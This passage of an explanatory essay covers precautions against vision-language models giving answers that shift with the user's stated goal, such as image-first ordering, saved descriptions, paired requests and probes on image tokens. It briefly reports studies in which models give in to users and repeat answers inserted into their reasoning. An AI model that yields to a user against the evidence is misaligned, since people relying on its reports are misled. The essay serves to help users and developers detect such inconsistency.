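Putting the image before the request is the simplest precaution. In a typical VLM, this order keeps the request from changing the image tokens, which removes one possible cause of inconsistency. Most of the models that Abhinandan and colleagues tested also answered more accurately in this order, but that doesn't show their answers become more consistent across goals.

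The request can still influence the answer, and a system prompt or an earlier message can influence the image tokens. In models with a joint mask, such as PaliGemma, the order doesn't prevent the request from influencing the image tokens. The software behind a closed model may also change the order.

A second precaution is to ask for a free description before asking the real question, and to keep a copy. The description can't depend on a question the user hasn't yet asked, although it still depends on the words "Describe this" and anything that came before them. It may also omit the detail that matters. Asking for a long description makes such omissions less likely, but gives the model more opportunities to make mistakes.

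An early description doesn't reliably protect later answers. Islam and colleagues found that having already answered made some models less likely to give in to the user but others more likely. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that a model often repeated an earlier answer inserted into its reasoning. The inserted answers were correct, but an early mistake may carry over in the same way. It is safer to ask the real question in a new conversation and compare the answer with the saved description.

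Paired requests test whether a model's reports are consistent, and they work with closed models. In separate conversations, a user can ask whether the blade in a photograph extends past the edge, once for an inventory and once for a hazard check. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look again. The user learns less from agreement, because both answers may contain the same error. A developer can run the test on many photographs with known answers, which also shows whether a goal changes sensitivity or only the criterion.

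Developers with access to a model's activity can also compare its answer with the result of a probe on the image tokens. If the answer changes between two goals but the probe's result doesn't, the goal has probably acted after the image tokens. In an image-first VLM, the probe's result can't change between goals, so any inconsistency must arise later, but the probe can still show which answer fits the evidence in the tokens.

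Veikherman and colleagues made this comparison for wrong answers, though not for different goals. Using a probe, they found evidence for the right answer in most cases where the model answered wrongly, but strengthening attention to the object corrected only about a quarter of those cases. Comparing the probe's output with the model's answer can therefore flag an answer as doubtful much more often than this intervention can correct it. A probe also serves a purpose, because a researcher chose its labels and trained it to detect them. It can't recover details that the encoder didn't keep.

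None of these precautions makes the features purpose-free. Comparing models with different training objectives may expose assumptions that differ between them, but it can miss any they share. Fodor suggested that people can discover their own perceptual biases through observations that those biases don't affect. A user who doubts a model's report about the blade can likewise measure how far the blade extends past the edge.
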